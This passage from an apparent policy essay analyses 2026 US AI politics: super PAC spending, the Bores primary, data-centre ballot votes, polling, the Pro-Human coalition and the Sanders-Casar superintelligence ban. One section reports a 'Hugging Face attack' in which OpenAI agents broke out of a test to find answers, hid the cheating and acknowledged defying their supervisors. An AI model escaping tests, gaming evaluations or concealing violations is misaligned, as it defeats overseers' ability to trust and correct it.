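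Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, formed Public First in autumn 2025 to oppose Leading the Future and press for stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

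Anthropic is the kind of patron that Walker found behind many citizen groups, since it paid for a campaign that might benefit millions of people. But it also has a business to protect, and Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the spending, told the station that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". A lab is unlikely to fund a campaign to ban its own main product. Anthropic's money therefore helped solve the organising problem for moderate regulation but did little for a narrow-only policy.

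Anthropic prohibited the use of its gift on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The nonprofit that received the gift nevertheless gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to a Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money may have come from other donors, but Anthropic's gift could have helped indirectly by paying for work that those donors would otherwise have had to fund.

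Totals for AI election spending depend on the date and on which groups a tracker includes. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that in late June the publication Transformer counted $22 million from groups that favour light regulation and nearly $28 million from groups that favour more regulation. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that in mid-August White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted $55.5 million in spending by all AI groups on federal races. After the election, the tracker's total was $79 million across 68 seats.

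Claim 3 therefore held better for fundraising than for spending. By July the safety groups had still raised far less than the industry, but they had spent more on the primaries. Leading the Future finished the year with just over $20 million unspent.

### The Bores primary in New York

By June the two networks had fought over only one seat, New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, was running in the Democratic primary to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks, those that could injure more than 50 people, according to Newsday.

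Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. According to Rogelberg, pro-safety super PACs together spent $19 million supporting him, and Stan put Public First's share at about $15 million. Sledge put the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would leave only about $13 million for Public First. On any of these figures, the side that wanted regulation spent much more.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores had 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

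Lasher was not the industry's candidate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future had endorsed nobody in the race, and Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* suggested that this was because Bores's main rivals didn't share the group's views either. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

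Lasher had wealthy backing too, so his win does not show that the $19 million had no effect. A super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. He also had Nadler's support, and observers had expected him to win.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had nearly won him the race. That may be partly right, but with $19 million of advertising supporting him, Bores would probably have risen in the polls anyway.

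Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks both networks were partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. Legislators thinking of writing an AI bill have now seen that doing so can attract $8 million in attacks and about twice as much in support, which is much less frightening than the attacks alone. The industry may have helped defeat one supporter of regulation, but another won the seat.

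### South Carolina and the retreat to safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still reported $34 million in hand, according to The Intercept's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). It spent about $10 million on the general election in total, mostly in safe seats.

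Spending on safe seats produces impressive win records. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only the one with Bores. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that such records mean little, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

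White thinks this money buys or rewards loyalty, and a member of Congress with a safe seat can vote in an unpopular industry's favor at little risk. So the industry may have lost less influence by retreating than its defeats suggest.

Among competitive general-election races, pro-AI groups spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where they backed the Republican, Darline Graham. Estimates of the AI money behind her range from nearly $4.1 million (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*) to $4.8 million in Stan's account. Rouhandeh (2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*) put it at $4.5 million, more than three times what pro-AI groups had spent on any other candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

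White's results for other races with AI money follow much the same pattern.

| Race | AI-related spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million from a conservative AI group for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from the same group for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
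| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; later $612,000 from a pro-regulation group against her | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |

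Democrats won all six races. Public First lost in Alabama, where it had backed a Republican, and won in Colorado, where it had opposed one. Party therefore explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so a network that supported Republicans in close races was likely to lose regardless of what it wanted from them.

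Most voters would also have had trouble telling which candidate the AI industry preferred. Leading the Future and Public First largely kept AI out of their advertisements (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). They presumably thought other subjects would win more votes. South Carolina is better evidence of hostility to the industry, because Andrews made her opponent's link with data centres part of the campaign.

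These results weaken the crude version of claim 4, that money buys elections. They fit Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the side that spends more on an issue wins only about half the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The votes on data centres

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres the same day and sided against data centres in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that the measures were in 10 states, with 21 measures in Ohio, while Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states.

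Edgewater, Florida, wrote a data centre ban into its charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. Ten other Ohio cities and villages changed their charters with help from the grassroots group Conserve Ohio, and some of the measures won more than 70 per cent of the vote.

One reading is that an unorganised majority can beat an organised industry. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent heavily in Ohio, but voters there still sided against data centres. Politicians had also begun to follow voters before voting began. In September Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits, but he lost to a Democrat who wanted a moratorium.

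On another reading, the neighbours of a data centre are themselves a concentrated interest. In a hypothetical town of 8,000 households, a planned data centre would cost a typical household $2,000 in higher bills and lower house prices, and a $50,000 campaign would be sure to stop it. A typical household wouldn't pay for the campaign alone, but the owner of the house next to the site would, because that house would lose $100,000 of its value. That makes the town a privileged group in Olson's sense. If all the households shared the bill, each would pay only $6.25, and neighbours could easily see who had refused.

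Voters' stated reasons fit this second reading. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 65 per cent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. The most common reasons were electricity costs (72 per cent) and water use (64 per cent), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*.

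Georgia fits the first reading better. Utility bills became a campaign issue there, and Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996. Most people who pay those bills don't live near a data centre, and each loses too little to fund a lobby, so this was a win for a diffuse interest. But these customers could see the cost on their bills every month, and nobody can see the risk of catastrophe that way.

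The 40-to-1 tally probably exaggerates the hostility as well, because a town that welcomes a data centre has little reason to hold a vote on it.

Whichever reading is right, the votes are weak evidence about support for a narrow-only policy. Residents object to a data centre's noise, water use and power lines whether its chips run a chatbot or a protein model. A company could satisfy many of them by building its own power plant, which would not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

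The restrictions could still slow general AI as a side effect. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. One site under construction in Texas is meant mostly to serve Anthropic. But companies could build in other states or abroad instead, so the delay might be short.

### What voters say about limiting AI

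More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven per cent said the companies should slow down, and 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published twelve days earlier, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

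Superintelligence is less popular. At the end of September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it. The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64 per cent came from Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults a year earlier, described in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025).

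The polls' different answer options help reconcile the 58 per cent and the 30 per cent. Someone who wanted companies to slow down had to choose between supporting and opposing superintelligence in one poll, but could choose "slow down" in the other. Some people may also have thought of products they already use when asked about "powerful AI systems". None of these figures measures support for a strict narrow-only rule, which would take such products away.

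In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful AI development to racing ahead of countries like China. But they were divided over who should regulate AI (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

A popular policy may still win few votes if its salience is low, meaning that voters give it little weight when choosing a candidate. In June, Rogelberg reported that a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. By November, 56 per cent of voters in an NBC News exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

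AI probably became more salient in those five months, though the two figures exaggerate the change. Blue Rose compared AI with other issues, whereas voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues major. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it would count voters worried only about their electricity bills.

### Which dangers move people

Campaigners can try to make AI a more salient issue, but catastrophe seems to be a poor subject for that purpose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

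Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. They saw each message about three times, against different alternatives. Because they had to choose, they couldn't call every danger extremely serious.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which also performed most consistently. Existential risk came last. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, but even they ranked it fourth of the six.

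The test ranked messages against each other, so the last-placed theme might still persuade many people if they heard nothing else. Choosing a message in a survey is much easier than calling a legislator. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the winning theme may produce less action than its score suggests.

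Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns about everyday harms can create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. That could happen, but a politician who wins votes by promising to protect jobs and children can keep that promise with retraining schemes and age limits on chatbots. Neither would stop anyone from building a more capable general model. Campaigners who choose the most persuasive message may therefore get a law that does not address the larger risks.

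### How a shock can replace organisation

Unorganised people sometimes get their way after an alarming event. Millions of them learn about a danger from the news in the same week, whereas a campaign would have to spend heavily to reach them. Politicians then have a reason to act before the attention fades, even if no lobby is pressing them. A policy entrepreneur still has to turn the alarm into a bill, and what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics depends on such people.

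The Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026 was a shock. OpenAI's models broke out of a test to look for the answers. More than a thousand agents took part, according to Axios. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The attack gave people who worried about losing control of AI a real case to point to instead of a thought experiment.

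When Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence in September, he cited the attack and argued that it was irresponsible to let the companies continue if their own leaders admitted they were losing control. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, which Brockman said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

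Sanders could do this without solving Olson's problem. He already had a staff, a national following and reporters who would cover what he said, so taking up the cause required little extra money or effort. He also gains attention and credit from the bill whether or not it passes. A super PAC can't easily punish him for it, since he won re-election in 2024 and doesn't face voters again until 2030, if he runs.

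El-Sayed took a greater risk in Michigan. He campaigned for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, called AI the most important issue of the election, and won a competitive Senate seat. His victory shows that a candidate can support a ban and win, but it's unclear whether the ban helped him, because he tied AI closely to jobs and the cost of living, and Democrats did well almost everywhere.

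The attack doesn't seem to have changed ordinary people's views of AI much. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. That question could miss a growing fear of catastrophe. Seventy-three per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 38 per cent were very concerned. The attack may have mattered mainly because it gave politicians an occasion to use worries that voters already had.

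Shocks with identifiable victims may draw more public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. A break-in at a software company is harder for most people to picture, and the next shock may not come while a suitable bill is before Congress.

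### From winning votes to passing a law

An Ohio village can change its charter by majority vote in a single election. A federal ban on superintelligence needs a House majority, usually 60 of the 100 Senate votes, and the president's signature. Trump has said he opposes robust regulation. To override his veto, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber (67 senators if all of them voted), and the midterms gave neither party close to that.

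Congress had not passed a law regulating AI when Americans voted, as Mousicos noted. Rutinel, who sponsored a broad AI law in Colorado, and El-Sayed will add to the members of Congress who want stronger rules. Kovacevich expects a Democratic Congress to work on bipartisan AI legislation. But a bill that attracts Republican votes and Trump's signature would probably be far milder than a ban, and many Democrats who won in November never promised a ban.

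Even winners who promised strong action may have promised something unrelated to AI catastrophe. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, wants a data centre moratorium that lasts until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. She could fully keep that promise without limiting what any AI model can do.

The difficulty of passing federal laws also hurts the industry. Rogelberg argues that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state rules favours Anthropic. But Leading the Future's main goal, a national rulebook that overrides state laws, needs an act of Congress. The obstacles to a federal ban on general AI therefore also make it harder for the industry to override state laws like the RAISE Act. Such laws leave general models on sale, so the labs can accept them much more easily than a narrow-only policy.

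## Coalitions for and against a limit

A federal limit on general AI would need votes from both parties. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published in March, is the broadest attempt so far to build an alliance that could win them. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

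Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans in January, and none of them knew who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the guests included church leaders, union officials, progressives who had urged Sanders to run for president, and media figures from Trump's movement. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because companies tended to dominate such meetings through their size and money.

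According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), the coalition wrote its text at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. Even the least popular position won 94 per cent approval from those present. Agreement was easy partly because nobody had to give up one aim to get another.

The institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters has the same limitation. Seventy-three per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and nearly as many, 69 per cent, wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone had proved it safe. But when Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between dangers, messages about children did much better than messages about extinction.

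The alliance avoids some of the costs of organising that Olson described, because unions and churches already have members, staff and money. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers, but that they would be nervous if other unions and religious groups joined in. Signing doesn't commit an organisation to spend anything, though. The AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, did not sign. Its Tech Institute did, but added a statement that it supported the "spirit" of the principles and wanted work to be central to any debate about AI.

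### What the members want

Only about three of the 33 principles come close to a narrow-only rule. One would prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and most scientists agree that developers can build it safely. Another would forbid systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A third would require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control.

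The preamble favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools", but the signers do not distinguish between narrow and general tools. Most of their other principles concern children, privacy, monopolies and legal liability. A general chatbot could satisfy all of these principles while a narrow product violated many of them.

| Members | What they want | What a narrow-only rule would not give them |
|---|---|---|
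| Unions (American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA) | Secure jobs and a say in how employers use AI | Protection from narrow tools that do their members' work |
| Churches (Congress of Christian Leaders) | AI that doesn't replace human relationships | Rules for companion apps that count as narrow |
| Family groups (Parents RISE!, Institute for Family Studies) | Children safe from manipulation | Rules for narrow apps that harm children |
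| Progressives (Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen) | Less corporate power and widely shared gains | Limits on monopolies in narrow AI |
| Conservatives (Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck) | Human control, free speech and less power for Silicon Valley | Protection against abuse of power by a new federal agency |
| AI researchers (Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell) | A lower risk of catastrophe | Restraint in other countries, and rules for dangerous narrow tools |

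A rule that allowed only narrow AI would not cover some harmful tools. An app that only turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes is as narrow as AlphaFold, and schoolchildren have used such apps on their classmates. A program that only copies voices can take work from the actors in SAG-AFTRA. The unions would still gain something from the rule, because one general model threatens many kinds of office work, whereas a company has to build a separate narrow tool for each kind, and for some jobs the tool would cost more than it saved.

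Most members of the coalition for a limit care mainly about something other than general AI, so the labs could try to win some of them away with concessions on those other issues. For example, a lab could offer family groups strict age checks on its chatbot, or accept a law giving unions more say over AI at work. Either concession would hurt its business far less than losing its main product.

### How the alliance met the Sanders-Casar bill

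Sanders and Bannon both spoke in favor of limits at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on 15 September 2026. The conference was meant to get Congress to act faster, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026). Sanders and Casar introduced their bill eight days later.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", Fortune reported. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, also supported a ban. Endorsing the bill is riskier for employees than signing the July employees' letter, because the bill would stop work their employers are doing now.

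The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants stronger safeguards, declined to endorse the bill. Roll Call reported that its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, so he may object less to the bill's goal than to America acting first.

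Someone could consistently sign the declaration and oppose the bill. The declaration's prohibition ends if scientists and the public are satisfied, while the bill's is permanent. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also impose a pause and create a new department that would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence somebody built. A conservative who distrusts both Silicon Valley and Washington might well worry about that department as much as about the AI labs.

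Legislators also have milder ways to show concern. On the day that Sanders and Casar announced their plan, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that the bill would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

### Whether a broad alliance is worth its price

In *Seductive Salience*, the commentator Anton Leicht argues that making AI more salient is risky for anyone who wants a carefully drafted law. Politicians attach a popular issue to whatever they already campaign on. Sanders, for instance, treats AI as another case of corporations threatening ordinary people. Support for action then rises and falls with how voters feel about the economy or big technology companies, and a law written to satisfy those feelings may do little about the danger.

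Leicht accepts that broad alliances are good at blocking proposals. When the industry's allies in Congress tried to suspend state AI laws in 2025, Nashville musicians and Bannon's listeners could oppose the suspension together without agreeing on anything else. Such an alliance has more trouble agreeing on what the law should be. For subjects that need precision, including frontier safety and treaties, Leicht would rather have experts and companies settle the details before the public becomes involved. He admits that this delays the public's say and that this objection troubles him.

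Advocates of a mass movement think experts have already had their chance. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other groups. He expects protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw far more people than protests about extinction. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network cares most about extinction, but thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

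Experts have had some success without a mass movement. California and New York both passed AI safety laws, and private negotiation could produce more like them because the labs can accept audits and incident reports. It could hardly produce a strict rule allowing only narrow AI, since the labs would never agree to one.

Supporters of a strict rule therefore seem to need a mass movement, even if Leicht is right about its dangers. In the votes on data centres, residents blocked buildings without limiting what any model could do, and a mass movement could fail in the same way. Its organisers also can't choose who joins. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack. Opponents can use such an incident against everyone who wants a limit.

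A movement driven by public anger could make legislators willing to act while specialists drafted a precise text for them. But the specialists would need to write it early, and the movement's leaders would have to refuse a popular substitute, such as a ban on new data centres. They might not want to, since many of their members would be happy with the substitute.

### The quarrel over state laws

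This disagreement became public in June 2026 over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

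House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the Public First super PACs, ran ads against Trahan. The ads linked preemption to murders and school shootings and left out the draft's safety rules, according to Leicht in *The Flood*.

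Leicht liked the draft because it would have given the toughest state safety rules the force of federal law and strengthened the government body that tests frontier models. He thinks safety groups rejected real gains because their allies would not accept preemption, and that the advertisements will frighten other politicians away from unusual compromises. But he concedes that the bill would probably have failed anyway, and that it was not unreasonable for the groups to wait for a better offer.

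Waiting has worked fairly well so far. Democrats have since won Congress, and by late November technology companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC has contested every federal move to override state laws since December 2025. But a better offer would still have to get past Trump's veto.

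Federal preemption of state AI laws matters to a narrow-only policy mainly as something to trade. The industry wants it badly, so supporters of a limit could offer it in return for federal restrictions. AI safety groups might welcome that bargain. A union might lose a state law that already protected its members, and gain only a lower risk of catastrophe, which it would have benefited from even if it had refused the deal. Preemption would also be too little to offer for a strict rule, because a lab has no reason to give up its main product to escape state laws about that product.

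### Where the opposition could divide

The opponents of a limit have different motives too, and some would settle for much less than others.

| Motive | Who acts on it | What might reduce their opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Labs, chip makers, cloud companies | Permission to keep selling existing models |
| Rivalry with China | Trump, many security officials | Proof that China has accepted the same limit |
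| Growth | Finance ministries, regions with data centres | Wide use of narrow tools and a long notice period |
| Medical progress | Researchers, and think tanks that speak for patients | An exemption for medical research |
| Dislike of regulation | Free-market groups such as R Street | Liability laws in place of licences |

Profit and rivalry with China conflict most clearly over chips. Nvidia wants to sell them to China, while many security hawks want to block the sales. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, members of Congress from both parties objected. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican hawk, had already proposed that exported chips report their location. Aguirre's compute caps would rely on similar controls. A senator who would never vote for a limit might therefore help build the means to enforce one, and Nvidia would probably oppose him.

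People who dislike regulation also disagree about which government should regulate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although most Republicans wanted light rules for AI. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has since told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute to protect families from harmful companion apps. This is much narrower than a limit on general AI, but it gives campaigners a working relationship with a politician whom Sanders could hardly approach.

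These conflicts would do little to help a strict rule pass, because most opponents would still unite against it. A limit that spared existing models and took effect only when China joined would leave each group with less at stake.

### Terms that could move opponents

Legislators can change who opposes a limit by changing what it exempts and when it starts. They could also compensate the labs' owners, but buying out even one lab worth $1.5 trillion would be very expensive.

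Frontier labs that want a slower pace would find a limit easier to accept if it spared the models they already sell and bound their rivals equally. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI and Meta have said they would stop development if a system became too dangerous to handle. A law that spared existing models would let them keep that promise without losing customers to each other, so their response to it would be a fair test of their sincerity.

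Delaying a limit would help some owners much more than others. Suppose a limit would wipe out all of a company's future profits, which investors discount by 12 per cent a year. If the profits would have stayed level, starting the limit five years later reduces the loss by 43 per cent. If they would have grown by 8 per cent a year, the delay reduces the loss by only 17 per cent, because more of the company's value lies in the distant future. A delay would therefore do little for a lab's shareholders, but more for a data centre owner, whose chips would be nearly worthless in five years anyway.

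Specialist AI firms would benefit from a carve-out and a delay. A firm that has trained its own narrow model needs an exemption it can rely on for years, and a fixed compute threshold would give it more certainty than a regulator's judgment of what counts as narrow. A firm whose product runs on Claude needs a delay so that it has time to replace Claude. But a law that took effect in five years would not help supporters who expect a catastrophe before then, even if the delay won over many firms.

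Patients would want more than permission to use today's medical tools, since the treatment they hope for may depend on a model nobody has built. Legislators could let a few closely supervised laboratories use general AI for medical research. This would answer the strongest medical objection to a limit, but the dangerous systems would still exist, and other industries would soon ask for the same exemption.

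A treaty trigger would keep the law from taking effect until certain other countries adopted the same limit. It might win over security hawks, and perhaps Steinhauser's Alliance, because America would not have to stop while China continued. Some labs might support it only because they expected the treaty to fail. A trigger would also let a foreign government block the law by refusing to sign. Legislators could reduce that danger by requiring adoption only by countries that together hold, say, 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, but any such formula would have to include China.

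States without frontier labs have less to lose from a limit. A treaty could win more of them over by guaranteeing them access to the best narrow tools and a share in running the inspections. Their support would not bind America or China, but they could refuse to host data centres for companies trying to avoid the rules.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments used most of these terms in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The costs fell on a few chemical companies, while the benefit went to everyone, including people not yet born.

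DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, argued for years that the science was too uncertain to justify strict rules. It began supporting international limits in 1986, but in early March 1988 its chairman still told three senators that the company would not stop making CFCs. Later that month, after a scientific panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over much of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

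The evidence probably mattered, but so did DuPont's commercial position. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it had a good chance of leading the market for substitutes. It also faced the threat of American rules that would not bind its European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind them too. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered.

The Montreal Protocol's terms made it easier to join. It took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Asthma inhalers were exempt until substitutes were ready, although many American patients then had to pay more for the patented replacements.

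The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As substitutes improved, governments tightened this to a nearly complete ban by 1996. Members could vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list, without asking every parliament to ratify the change. An AI treaty with a similar procedure could keep lowering its compute cap as algorithms improved, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of Aguirre's plan.

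The protocol is also evidence against the stronger version of Leicht's argument. Millions of Americans had stopped buying CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and the subject was highly salient, yet officials produced a precise treaty that could change with the science. However, scientists could measure both the chemicals in the air and the damage to the ozone layer. Nobody can measure the risk from general AI that way, so a company that wants to doubt it can keep doing so for much longer.

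DuPont's switch to supporting limits on CFCs is a poor guide to what a frontier lab would do. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a set of narrow tools can't do everything that a general model does. General models also matter far more to OpenAI and Anthropic than CFCs did to DuPont. If an AI company came to support a limit, as DuPont did, it would more likely be a diversified one such as Google.

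### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened to American reforms after they passed. The reforms he chose, like a limit on general AI, promised to benefit the public but harm organised groups. They tended to last when they broke up the alliance behind the old policy and led companies to make investments that depended on the new one.

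Congress voted in 1978 to stop controlling airline fares and routes, and later closed the agency that had controlled them. New airlines entered the market, established ones rebuilt their networks, and several famous companies failed. Before long hardly anyone powerful wanted the old system back. Farm reform, by contrast, left the farm lobby as strong as ever. In 1996 Congress replaced crop subsidies tied to prices with payments set in advance that would shrink over time. When prices fell two years later, Congress voted for emergency aid, and in 2002 it brought back payments tied to prices.

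The Montreal Protocol fits Patashnik's account well. Once DuPont and its competitors had built factories for substitutes, they would have lost money if CFCs had become legal again.

The Glass-Steagall Act shows how a restriction can weaken over time. Congress passed it in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, to keep ordinary banking apart from the riskier business of underwriting and dealing in securities. It restrained large banks for half a century. But it barred a bank from owning a company only if that company was "engaged principally" in the securities business, and regulators had to decide what that phrase meant. In 1987 the Federal Reserve let a bank-owned company earn up to 5 per cent of its revenue from securities that banks themselves could not deal in. It raised the limit to 10 per cent in 1989 and 25 per cent in 1996. Congress repealed the main remaining barriers in 1999.

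Securities firms had long defended the Glass-Steagall Act because it kept banks out of their market. By the 1990s many wanted to merge with banks, and the law lost some of its best-organised defenders. Specialist AI firms could also change sides. They might support a narrow-only rule while it protected them from general models, then oppose it when they wanted to build one. "General" is also at least as hard to define as the Act's phrase "engaged principally", so a regulator under pressure could permit a little more each year without a vote in Congress.

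By Patashnik's reasoning, a temporary pause is unlikely to create lasting support for a limit. If companies expected the Sanders-Casar pause to end within a year or two, the labs would keep their researchers ready to restart, and investors would have little reason to fund narrow alternatives. Controls built into chips would help less than they seem to, because a government that changed its mind could approve every request for computing time.

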